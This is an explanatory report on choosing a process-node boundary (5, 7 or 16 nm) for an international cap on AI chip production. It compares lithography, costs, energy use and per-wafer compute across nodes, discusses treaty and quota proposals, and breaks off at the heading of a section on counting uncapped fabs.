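# Choosing the process-node line in a cap on AI chip production

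## What the line is and what it has to decide

A cap on AI chip production is a legal limit on how many AI chips the world's factories may make in a year, or on the total computing power of those chips. An AI chip is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Companies train large models on thousands of these chips at a time. Several groups of researchers want governments to be able to slow or stop that training, and most of their proposals rely on controlling the hardware, because inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than software.

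Few companies make these chips, which is much of the appeal of a production cap. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Nearly all came from one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The main exception is China's Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. AI chip production needs fewer than 20 chip factories, or *fabs*, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of ways to check compliance with an AI treaty.

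That count describes a world without a cap. Once a cap makes the best chips scarce and expensive, other fabs have a reason to start making AI chips, including fabs that now make chips for cars and routers and could produce only slow, power-hungry AI processors. So the cap needs a boundary. Inspectors have to find, count and keep visiting every fab inside it, including phone-chip production lines, where they must confirm that no AI chips are being made. Fabs outside the boundary are free to make any chips.

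One obvious place to draw the line is at a *process node*, a generation of manufacturing technology that the industry names in nanometres (nm), such as 28 nm, 16 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means a more advanced process. A *line at 7 nm* caps AI chips made at the 7 nm node and at more advanced nodes, such as 5 nm and 3 nm, but not those made at 10 nm, 16 nm or 28 nm. Describing a less advanced fab as "below the line" can be confusing because its node number is larger, so "capped" and "uncapped" are safer terms. The serious candidates are lines at 5 nm, 7 nm and 16 nm. Moving the line from 5 nm to 16 nm widens the cap, so inspectors have to cover more fabs and more ordinary products are caught up in the inspections.

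### How a fab makes a chip

Chipmaking starts from a *wafer*, a thin polished disc of silicon, 300 mm across on the advanced processes. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the cycle that follows. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, develop the pattern, etch away the material it leaves exposed, and repeat the cycle for the next layer. This takes hundreds of steps, and more than a thousand for some products, according to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Another machine then cuts the wafer into rectangular *dies*, each one a chip. The *yield* is the share of dies that work. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones,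 and the processors in AI chips are among the largest made.

Engineers design each chip for one node at one manufacturer, using specifications that the fab supplies. IAPS puts the design time for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer. If the line were set at 5 nm, Nvidia could not send the same design to a 7 nm fab. But it already has proven designs for the older nodes, so it would not have to start from scratch.

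Node names no longer correspond to a real length on the chip, as they once did, and each manufacturer now picks its own. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", and Samsung's "8 nm" process is a refinement of its 10 nm one. An enforceable rule would have to refer to something inspectors can measure.

The labels still reflect physical differences. A transistor is a switch in which a gate turns the current through a channel on or off. In the older *planar* type, the channel lies flat in the silicon and the gate sits on top. As transistors shrank towards 20 nm, the gate had less control over the channel, and current leaked through switches that were supposed to be off. In a *FinFET*, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides, which restores control and lets the chip run at lower voltage. TSMC adopted FinFETs at 16 nm and Samsung at 14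 nm. A 16 nm line is therefore close to the divide between planar transistors and FinFETs, but not exactly on it, because Intel had already adopted FinFETs at 22 nm.

The other divide is between two kinds of machine that print the patterns. *DUV* (deep ultraviolet) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and the newer *EUV* (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5 nm. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is k × wavelength ÷ NA, where NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers, and k is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. For the best DUV machines of the usual type, which have an NA of 1.35, the narrowest line is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. Each line needs a gap of the same width next to it, so the pattern can repeat every 72 nm in theory and about every 80 nm in a working fab.

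The finest wires on a 28 nm chip repeat roughly every 90 nm, which a fab can print in one exposure. At 16 nm they repeat about every 64 nm, so the fab has to split the layer into two passes, a technique called *multi-patterning*. At 7 nm the wires repeat about every 40 nm and the fins are even closer together, so some layers take as many as four passes. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield. An EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 has a theoretical limit of about 10 nm by the same formula, and fabs use it to print the roughly 30 nm spacing of a 5 nm chip in one exposure.

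A fab can make 7 nm chips without EUV machines, as TSMC did with its first 7 nm process, but making 5 nm chips without them is very laborious. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and the United States and its allies restrict their export. Owning an EUV machine is also not enough to run a 5 nm fab. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* stresses that a fab needs complete, qualified production lines, service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment.

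A modern AI chip combines a processor die with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. *Advanced packaging* joins the processor and memory closely in one package. TSMC's version, CoWoS, puts six stacks around the processor in Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component and was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

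HBM and packaging matter to the choice of line because neither depends on the processor's node. Nvidia's V100, a 16 nm class chip, already used HBM, so a control on HBM would cover AI chips that a line at 5 nm or 7 nm would miss. Packaging lets a designer combine dies from different nodes, with an expensive node for the arithmetic and a cheaper one for the rest. A finished package may therefore have no single node, so a node line has to apply to dies.

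### The three candidate lines

The table lists the nodes on which companies have built most AI chips, the year TSMC began volume production on each, and each node's status under the three lines. The 16 nm class includes the 16, 14 and 12 nm processes.

| Node | Volume production | Transistor | Usual lithography | Typical AI chips | 5 nm line | 7 nm line | 16 nm line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
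| 28 nm | 2011 | Planar | DUV, one pass per layer | Google TPU v1, Nvidia K80 | Uncapped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| 16 nm class | 2015 | FinFET | DUV, two passes on the finest layers | Nvidia V100, Google TPU v3 | Uncapped | Uncapped | Capped |
| 7 nm | 2018 | FinFET | DUV, up to four passes; EUV on some layers in later versions | Nvidia A100, Google TPU v4 | Uncapped | Capped | Capped |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | FinFET | EUV on the finest layers | Nvidia H100 | Capped | Capped | Capped |

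The 20 nm and 10 nm nodes are missing because hardly any designers of data-centre AI chips used them. They would be uncapped under a 16 nm line and a 7 nm line respectively. However, Samsung's 8 nm process belongs to the 10 nm family, and Nvidia used it in 2020 for a generation of gaming GPUs and for the A40, a data-centre card with the same processor. A 7 nm line, read literally, would leave those chips uncapped, so the V100 would not be the best uncapped processor.

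### Who has proposed limits on output

Most proposals for controlling AI through hardware don't include limits on chip production. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two. Export controls on finished chips, registers of chip locations and on-site inspection of data centres are all more common.

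One of the two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes that governments allot production quotas to their chipmakers under an international agreement. A company would need a licence to produce above a set volume, and it would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger for inspectors to compare with factory output and shipping data. The proposal is modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly quotas for controlled medicines, and on OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, whose members have often pumped more than their quotas. It would define the chips it covers by performance, using density of compute, memory bandwidth or scores on a standard benchmark.

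A performance test of this kind is a better way than a node name to decide whether a given chip counts. But inspectors can't use it to choose which fabs to visit, because it requires a chip to test, and a fab that has never made an AI chip could start next month. The two can work together, with the node used first to select the fabs and the performance test then used to select the chips that count against the quota.

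The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that argues for halting work on superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. Article VI lets an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to keep any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty with a head start.

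The draft text defines AI chips by function, as circuits designed primarily for AI computation, and leaves the exact definition to an unwritten annex. It also makes AI chips a subset of "advanced computer chips", which it defines as those made on processes at least as advanced as 28 nm. The production limit therefore already has an outer edge at 28 nm, wider than any of the three candidate lines. Scher and colleagues use the node mainly in a different rule, however, which restricts sales of ordinary advanced chips to countries outside the treaty. Inside the treaty, ordinary chips are not limited. In their commentary they concede that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, so they use a cluster's total computing power to decide what needs monitoring.

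They also consider a total ban on new AI chips, in case tracking proves unworkable. Even a ban would need on-site inspectors to check that the fabs make only other kinds of chip, so it would not solve the boundary problem.

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an April blog post, the AI safety researcher Krueger (2026) goes further and would get rid of both the advanced chips and the factories that make them. He comes closer than the treaty drafters to the question of where to stop. He writes that a robust version might need to cover more, and that the job gets harder the further back in computing history it has to reach. He also thinks consumers would lose little if the world reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have barely improved, but he gives no figures for their losses. The leading edge ten years before his post was the 16 nm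 class, so reversing a decade of progress, taken literally, would mean something close to a line at 7 nm.

A plan that starts from inspections can still lead to limits on output. Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would register and inspect AI chip factories and put companies under a common ceiling on compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, reports the plan's estimate that 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train one frontier model. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice today's level, which it would reach in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, the plan would consider tradable production permits or a redesign of consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. So even people who set out to regulate only specialised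 AI chips worry about ordinary ones, though only at a very high volume. Their worry also concerns consumer chips in general, many of which come from the most advanced nodes.

### The two aims

The limits in the MIRI draft and the quota proposal serve different purposes, and this difference matters more to the choice of node than the wording of either document.

The MIRI draft aims to stop any training run above a low, fixed size, measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions) in the run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23, and would require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. They call these numbers best guesses. Developers already train models above the top threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took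 about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 as of 2025. The drafters chose a low threshold as a buffer, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

Very little hardware reaches 10^24. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half the peak rate, and on that basis 16 H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. On the same assumptions, a developer who wanted to finish within 90 days would need about 130 H100s:

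10^24 ÷ (0.5 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 130

At the mid-2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, that is about $4 million of chips. Time makes it worse. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. After two years of that, a developer would need a ninth of the hardware, or about 14 H100s, which is under the 16 that the draft would allow outside monitored sites. (This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research on algorithms as well.)

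Fabs for older nodes are also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to become easier as the compute needed for a violation falls, but they think hidden data centres would become impossible to find long before hidden fabs did.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a quota on output to slow the scaling of the largest systems and give regulators time to put safety tests in place. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in three years. A line can let a small amount of production escape the cap and still serve the quota's purpose, as long as the uncapped fabs cannot supply computing power on the scale of the frontier at a price that frontier developers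 would pay.

Nvidia's H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its P100, a 16 nm class chip from 2016. That gap overstates the disadvantage of older nodes, and so the effect of a cap, because much of the gain came from better chip design and less precise arithmetic, both of which a designer could use on a 16 nm process.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 5 nm line left uncapped a set of 7 nm fabs that made 50,000 chips a year of the A100's class. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's computing power, so the year's output would equal about 16,000 H100s. That is negligible beside the roughly 20 million AI chips already in the world, and a regulator who cared only about the pace of the frontier could ignore it. But it would be enough for some 120 simultaneous 90-day runs at 10^24 FLOP each, so the line would fail badly if the aim were to limit runs of that size,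 unless inspectors also tracked the uncapped chips after they left the fab.

The opposite failure can also happen if the quota counts chips. The raw performance of an AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If a treaty set the line at 16 nm, shut out nearly all stray production and froze the number of chips made on the capped nodes, the computing power of each year's output could still grow about tenfold in five years (1.6^5 ≈ 10.5), assuming designers kept up that pace.

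## Estimating the AI compute in a wafer at each node

To compare the three lines, a regulator has to know how much AI computing power a fab could get from one wafer at each node. No manufacturer publishes that number. For a first estimate, the regulator can take a chip that has already been sold and multiply its speed by the number of working chips on a wafer.

### From a chip to a wafer

Rectangular dies leave some silicon unused at the edge of a round wafer. For a die of area A (in mm²), a common approximation to the number of whole dies on a 300 mm wafer is:

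π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

The H100's processor measures 814 mm², which gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer. If a process leaves one defect in every 10 cm² and the defects fall at random, only 44% of dies this large (e^−0.814) have no defects. More than 44% are usable because designers build in spare circuits. Nvidia puts 144 processing cores on the H100's die and sells it with 132 in use, so one bad core doesn't ruin the chip. Actual yields are commercial secrets, so Epoch AI estimates them from public specifications and analysts' reports. The table assumes a 70% yield for every chip.

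| | Google TPU v1 | Nvidia V100 | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 28 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm class |
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 92, in 8-bit | 125, in 16-bit | 312, in 16-bit | 989, in 16-bit |
| Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | 34 | 900 | 1,555 | 3,350 |
| Rated power (watts) | 75 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Peak operations per joule (trillion) | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.4 |
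| Die area (mm²) | up to 331 | 815 | 826 | 814 |
| Working dies per wafer | about 124 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Peak speed per wafer (quadrillion operations a second) | 11.4, in 8-bit | 5.5 | 13.7 | 43.5 |

On this measure, a 5 nm wafer supplies about three times as much computing power as a 7 nm wafer and eight times as much as a 12 nm one. From the V100 to the H100, peak speed rose 7.9-fold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, rose only 3.7-fold. Much of the disagreement about old nodes comes from that difference.

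Wafers of two 28 nm designs differ nearly fortyfold in operations per second, mostly because of precision and specialisation, so the 28 nm column needs careful reading. Google's first TPU works only with 8-bit integers and can run trained models but not train them. A wafer of TPUs matches about six H100s in 8-bit work, which would put 28 nm level with the V100's wafer, but each TPU has only a hundredth of an H100's memory bandwidth. Nvidia's K80 is a general-purpose GPU with two dies, each capable of about 4.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so a wafer of those dies supplies only about 0.3 quadrillion operations a second.

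Chip design can add a lot of compute without a new node. Nvidia's V100 came out a year after its P100, on the same class of node and with the same 300 W rating. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 21 trillion for the P100. Part of the gain comes from a larger die, but the V100 is still 4.4 times as fast per square millimetre because Nvidia added circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices.

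### Are old chips too expensive to run?

If older chips were far too expensive to use, the choice of line would matter little, because nobody would want uncapped AI chips. Khan and Mann (2020) came close to that view in *AI Chips*, which they wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University when the US government was considering how to control AI technology. They concluded that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much overall as the newest ones, because their larger transistors use so much electricity.

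Their cost model starts from Nvidia's P100, which has a 610 mm² die. It assumes a hypothetical 5 nm GPU of the same size with 90.7 billion transistors, and estimates what that many transistors would cost on older nodes, where they take up more area. The wafer price is the value of the factory equipment that one wafer uses up, plus the manufacturer's other costs and profit.

| Node | Equipment used up per wafer | Other costs and profit | Price per wafer | Price per GPU | GPUs per wafer |
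|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $993 | $2,990 | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $1,494 | $4,498 | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $2,330 | $7,016 | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $4,235 | $12,753 | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

The last column is the wafer price divided by the GPU price. 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), a Chinese press account of the report, lists the other items for the 5 nm GPU as $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, which bring the total to $426.

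The silicon for a 16 nm GPU costs only 39% more than for its 5 nm equivalent, so a tenfold cost gap would have to come almost entirely from electricity. Shipped chips allow a rough check. An H100 running at its rated 700 W all year uses about 6,100 kWh, which costs about $490 at 8 cents a kWh. Matching its peak speed takes about eight 12 nm V100s, which together draw 2,400 W and use about $1,660 of electricity a year. If the chip costs $426, electricity costs more than the chip within a year. But the V100s' electricity bill is only 3.4 times the H100's, so 12 nm chips could not be ten times as costly as 5 nm ones even if electricity were the only expense. Khan and Mann's comparison went back to 90 nm, and on these figures a tenfold penalty can only apply to nodes older than the 16 nm class.

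The larger problem is that nobody can buy an H100 for $426. The mid-2025 price was about $30,000, and four years of electricity adds less than 7% to that. Epoch AI's 2023 study *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* likewise puts energy at only a small fraction of the cost of computation. A cap would raise the price of capped chips further. A buyer who switched to eight V100-class chips would pay about $4,700 more for electricity over four years, plus the cost of the extra memory and servers, and might well still spend less overall. Khan and Mann's conclusion was reasonable for companies choosing between freely available chips at production cost, but it doesn't apply in a market where the better chip is rationed.

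Wafer prices are uncertain too. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, a study of which node is cheapest for specialised data-centre chips, used $11,100 for a 16 nm wafer, nearly three times Khan and Mann's figure for 2020. One reason is that Khan and Mann treat most of the equipment in a 16 nm fab as already paid off, which lowers their wafer price. Their figures for the initial investment per wafer of yearly capacity, $11,220 for 16 nm and $16,746 for 5 nm, are much closer together than their wafer prices. Someone who built a new 16 nm fab to get round a cap would not get the lower price, but owners of existing fabs would.

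Designing a chip for an older node is also much cheaper. The research firm International Business Strategies estimates that a design costs $62.9 million at 28 nm and $476 million at 5 nm, according to the Chinese press account. Khazraee and colleagues estimate that the masks alone cost $2.25 million at 28 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. A company too small to attempt a 5 nm AI chip could therefore afford a 28 nm one.

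### How much of a new node's speed a model can use

A processor that can do nine times as much arithmetic does not finish its work nine times as fast if it has to wait for data. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, models this effect and concludes that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up typical language-model work by at most 2.9 times.

The model sorts the steps of an AI program into kinds according to what holds them up. Bandwidth-bound steps wait for memory. Compute-bound steps keep the arithmetic circuits busy. A small remainder, the latency-bound steps, suffers from delays in fetching scattered pieces of data. If b, c and l are the shares of running time that each kind takes on the old chip, and s is the factor by which the new chip speeds up each kind, then:

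speed-up = 1 ÷ (b ÷ s_b + c ÷ s_c + l ÷ s_l)

The overall speedup from a new node follows Amdahl's law, so it depends on how much each kind of step speeds up and how much of the running time that step takes. Bandwidth-bound steps have a speedup, s_b, of 1 because HBM doesn't depend on the processor's node. For compute-bound steps, a 5 nm circuit takes 0.22 of the area of the same circuit at 12 nm, so 4.5 times as many fit on the die. Each also switches in 0.51 of the time, so it runs 1.96 times as fast, and the combined speedup, s_c, is 8.9. For latency-bound steps, the article tries several powers of the area gain, and the square root, 2.1, reproduces its main results.

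For language models the article takes 64% of the time as compute-bound, 10% as latency-bound and the remaining 26% as bandwidth-bound. At 5 nm that gives:

1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 8.9 + 0.10 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 2.6

Arithmetic takes about a fifth of the new running time, and waiting for memory, which didn't improve, takes most of the rest. Even an infinitely fast processor could speed up the work by at most 1 ÷ 0.26, or 3.8 times.

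| Relative to 12 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per die | 1 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Language-model speed per die | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Price of a wafer | 1 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Peak speed per wafer dollar | 1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Language-model speed per wafer dollar | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

So, for dies of equal size, 5 nm is nine times better than 12 nm or only about a fifth better, depending on the row. A buyer who wants to run language models and asks whether uncapped chips are a tolerable substitute should look at the last row, where the gap nearly vanishes. With Khan and Mann's prices it reverses: a 5 nm wafer costs 4.3 times as much as a 16 nm one, so the older wafer gives about 1.6 times as much language-model speed per dollar. (The price data are shaky. Semiconductor Engineering's *How To Compare Chips* reports an industry consensus that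 cost per transistor now rises with each node, while *Defying Moore* has it falling by almost half from 12 nm to 5 nm.)

A regulator setting a cap needs to know how much computing power a fixed number of uncapped wafers can add to the world, and wafer prices don't affect that. The 2.6 figure applies to work limited by memory, and the 8.9 figure to work that is almost entirely arithmetic. The 8.9 figure is closer for a limit that counts the operations in a training run, as MIRI's does, because training a large model is mostly multiplying large matrices.

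Wafer cost also excludes most of the price of a finished chip. Replacing one 5 nm die with 2.6 dies at 12 nm takes 2.6 times as much HBM and packaging, since every die in the model has the same memory. Where HBM is the scarce part, each stack therefore supports 2.6 times as much compute at 5 nm as at 12 nm, whatever the wafers cost.

### Weak points in the 2.9

The article checks its formula against real chips by predicting the A100's performance gain over the V100. For BERT, a small language model from 2018 that is a standard benchmark, the predicted gain is 2.3 times and the measured gain is 2.1. For a recommendation model, the figures are 1.8 and 1.2. These results are decent support for the formula, but they don't test the assumption about memory, because the check takes as an input the roughly 1.7-fold increase in bandwidth that Nvidia gave the A100.

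The estimated gain depends heavily on the shares of running time. The article says its 64% share comes from a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, but Amdahl's law needs the shares on the older chip. If 64% describes the newer chip, the calculation should run backwards from it, which makes the gap between 12 nm and 3 nm nearly ten times instead of 2.9. Measurements on the V100 suggest the published answer isn't that far off. BERT training on that chip spends 72% of its time on compute-bound steps and 25% on bandwidth-bound ones, which gives a gain of 2.9 at 5 nm and 3.2 at 3 nm.

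Both profiles describe a small model on a single GPU. The article also counts a step as compute-bound if it uses more than a fifth of the chip's matrix circuits, which is a generous test. Training a large model may well spend a bigger share of time on arithmetic, and if that share is 90%, the gain from 12 nm to 5 nm rises to 5 times. Generating text spends a smaller share on arithmetic, since the chip has to read the model's weights for every new word or part of a word.

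Data from 2026 show that memory matters for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index of inference performance (inference means running a finished model) that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### Specialised designs on old nodes

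*Defying Moore* then examines how far better design can make up for an old node, using Galileo, a 12 nm chip design with a grid of small identical cores. A GPU keeps large stores of intermediate data so that it can run many kinds of program, and Galileo removes most of the hardware for this. Small helper processors send data to the cores that need it before the cores request it, and a dedicated circuit rearranges matrices as they arrive. These changes let the chip run closer to its theoretical speed and read less from external memory.

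The article simulates two versions. The first, G7, has about the same peak speed as the A100, at 324 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its die is 498 mm², compared with 840 mm² for the A100 (the article's rounded figure). On standard benchmarks, it trains models 2.2 times as fast as the A100 and runs them 2.5 times as fast. The article also claims 6 to 7 times the energy efficiency, though the chips' rated powers, 200 W for the G7 and 250 W for the A100, would suggest a factor nearer 3.

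To match the H100's peak speed, G5 would need a die larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Its die is therefore limited to 830 mm², and its peak to 590 trillion operations a second. It is still 1.1 times as fast as the H100 in training and 1.4 times as fast in inference. The comparison uses the slower plug-in card version of the H100, which peaks at 756 trillion operations a second; the version in most AI data centres reaches 989 trillion.

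There are several reasons not to take G5 as proof that a 12 nm fab can replace a 5 nm one:

- It exists only as a simulation, with a clock of 2.4 GHz, while Nvidia ran the V100 at about 1.5 GHz on the same node.
- It has 32 GB of memory and the H100 has 80. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB in 16-bit form, so its weights alone fill two H100s or five G5s.
- It loses to the H100 on BERT training, the benchmark closest to today's language models. The article puts this down to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12 nm chip could also adopt.
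- The comparison covers one chip at a time and leaves out training clusters. The article cites work in which perfect communication between chips improved performance by 10 to 40%. A cluster of many weaker chips has more communicating to do.
- Nothing stops a designer from using the same ideas at 5 nm, which would reopen the gap.

The last objection carries less weight under a cap than in a competitive market. If the treaty limits 5 nm production, the possibility of a better 5 nm chip matters little to the regulator, because the threat from uncapped production depends on its absolute output. Software is the more practical obstacle. Nvidia's rivals have struggled for years to get developers to move their programs to new hardware. According to the article, this is a significant hurdle, though scarcity might lower it.

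Specialised AI chips have been built on old nodes. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (Tam, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes Sunrise, which their company fabricated at 40 nm and bonded face to face with a die of ordinary memory. It performs 25 trillion operations a second on 110 mm² and 12 W. That is 0.23 trillion per square millimetre, compared with 0.15 and 0.18 trillion for the 16 nm and 12 nm chips in the paper's comparison and 1.12 trillion for the 7 nm chip. Per watt, Sunrise beats all three. These are the company's own figures for peak speed, and the chip has only about half a gigabyte of memory and an external link of 200 MB a second, so nobody could train a large model on it. It shows that a designer can get high bandwidth without HBM by bonding a memory die directly to the processor, and the processor's node hardly matters for that.

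Groq, a US company, sells a 14 nm inference chip with no external memory. *From LLM to Silicon* (Ganti and Xu, 2026) lists it at 594 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for one user of an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 230 for Nvidia's newer H200. But each Groq chip holds only about 230 MB, so the model's weights, which take up 15 GB in 16-bit form, need more than 60 chips. Chips made on an old node can give fast answers this way, but they use a great deal of silicon to do it.

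### Energy per operation and per memory access

Older nodes use more energy for arithmetic, but the increase is much smaller for moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that reading one bit from DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM, takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes 80 picojoules, as much as 530 operations. A newer processor node reduces the energy of the operation but barely changes that of the DRAM read. At 5 picojoules a bit, an H100 reading from its memory at full speed would use about 134 of its 700 watts on those reads.

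*Defying Moore* uses scaling factors that imply arithmetic takes 1.6 times less energy at 7 nm than at 12 nm and 2.3 times less at 5 nm, with no further reduction at 3 nm. Shipped chips improved more, with energy per operation falling 3.4 times from the V100 to the H100, so roughly a third of that progress (on a multiplicative scale) came from design. In *It's Getting Hot In Here*, an editorial for the analysis firm TechInsights, Gwennap similarly argues that new nodes bring many more transistors but only minor gains in power efficiency, so designers use the transistors and let the power rise. Khazraee and colleagues give an efficiency gain of 2.2 times from 28 nm to 16 nm. Multiplying that by 3.4 puts a 28 nm chip like the V100 at about 7.5 times the H100's energy per operation, not far from Khan and Mann's tenfold penalty.

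In 2026, two start-ups published estimates for newer designs, neither based on finished chips. Ganti and Xu used an automated search to lay out a chip for the same 8-billion-parameter model at seven nodes, with all the weights stored on the chip. Their analytical model gives 2.6 trillion operations per joule at 28 nm, 3.6 at 14 nm, 3.8 at 7 nm, 5.9 at 5 nm and 9.1 at 3 nm. The 5 nm design is only 1.6 times as efficient as the 14 nm one, partly because the designs at older nodes run at lower clock speeds, which saves energy.

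Speed per square millimetre differs far more in their results. It is 14 times higher at 5 nm than at 14 nm, and 135 times higher at 5 nm than at 28 nm. The 135 is too pessimistic for general use, because fitting 15 GB of weights on a 28 nm chip takes 3,545 mm², about four times the largest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and because their design runs at 250 MHz, while Google ran its first TPU, also a 28 nm chip, at 700 MHz. The 14 is more informative because it applies to work that never waits for external memory. It is somewhat worse for the older node than the 8.9 in *Defying Moore*.

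Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured how much of a modern GPU's energy goes into arithmetic. They simulated a 5 nm circuit gate by gate and found that one 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 0.246 picojoules. They then ran a small model on an Nvidia B300 for one to sixteen users at a time, and each token took between 391 and 1,120 times the energy of its arithmetic. The rest of the energy went into moving data and into the layers of software and control circuits that let a GPU run any model. They add that each new process improves logic much faster than wires and memory, so this overhead grows relative to the arithmetic.

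For small models with few users, most of the energy goes to things that newer nodes improve only slowly, so an old node loses little efficiency. In training, a newer node saves more of the electricity, because an H100 at peak speed uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, roughly five times the energy of the arithmetic alone.

### A range for each node

One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The table shows how many H100-equivalents one wafer supplies at a yield of 70%, the basic unit for estimating yearly output.

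| Node | Peak arithmetic | Language-model work, with the H100's memory on every die |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 1 to 2.5 | 4 to 9 |
| 16 nm class | 6 | 17 |
| 7 nm | 14 | 34 |
| 5 nm class | 44 | 44 |

The first column uses the V100, A100 and H100 as they shipped. The second column divides the H100's figure of 44 by the gains from *Defying Moore*, which are 2.6 for 12 nm and 1.3 for 7 nm.

The 28 nm row is an extrapolation, since no 28 nm chip did fast 16-bit training. Khazraee and colleagues find that a 16 nm die holds 3.2 times as many transistors as a 28 nm die and that the transistors switch 1.75 times as fast, so a 16 nm wafer could do 5.6 times as much arithmetic if heat were not a limit. Where heat is a limit, their cost figures imply a gain of only about 2.2 times. Dividing the V100's value of 6 by these two factors gives 1 to 2.5. Putting the same factors into the Amdahl formula gives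 4 to 9 for the second column.

For limiting the size of training runs, the first column is the safer estimate of what a fab could contribute with existing designs. The second column is more useful to a regulator concerned about running models at scale, but it holds only if the chipmaker can get 80 GB of fast memory for every die. Without HBM or a bonded substitute, an uncapped fab would fall short of the second column's figures at every node.

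A different yield would change every row in proportion. The 5 nm figure drops to 38 at 60% yield and rises to 50 at 80%. A fab that is new to its process, or that prints 7 nm layers in many passes without EUV machines, could have yields well below 60%. Better chip design would raise the figures. If G5 worked as simulated, a 12 nm wafer would supply about 26 H100-equivalents of peak arithmetic, more than four times the V100's figure. A ten-year treaty would give designers plenty of time to attempt such improvements.

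## Counting the fabs that each line leaves uncapped

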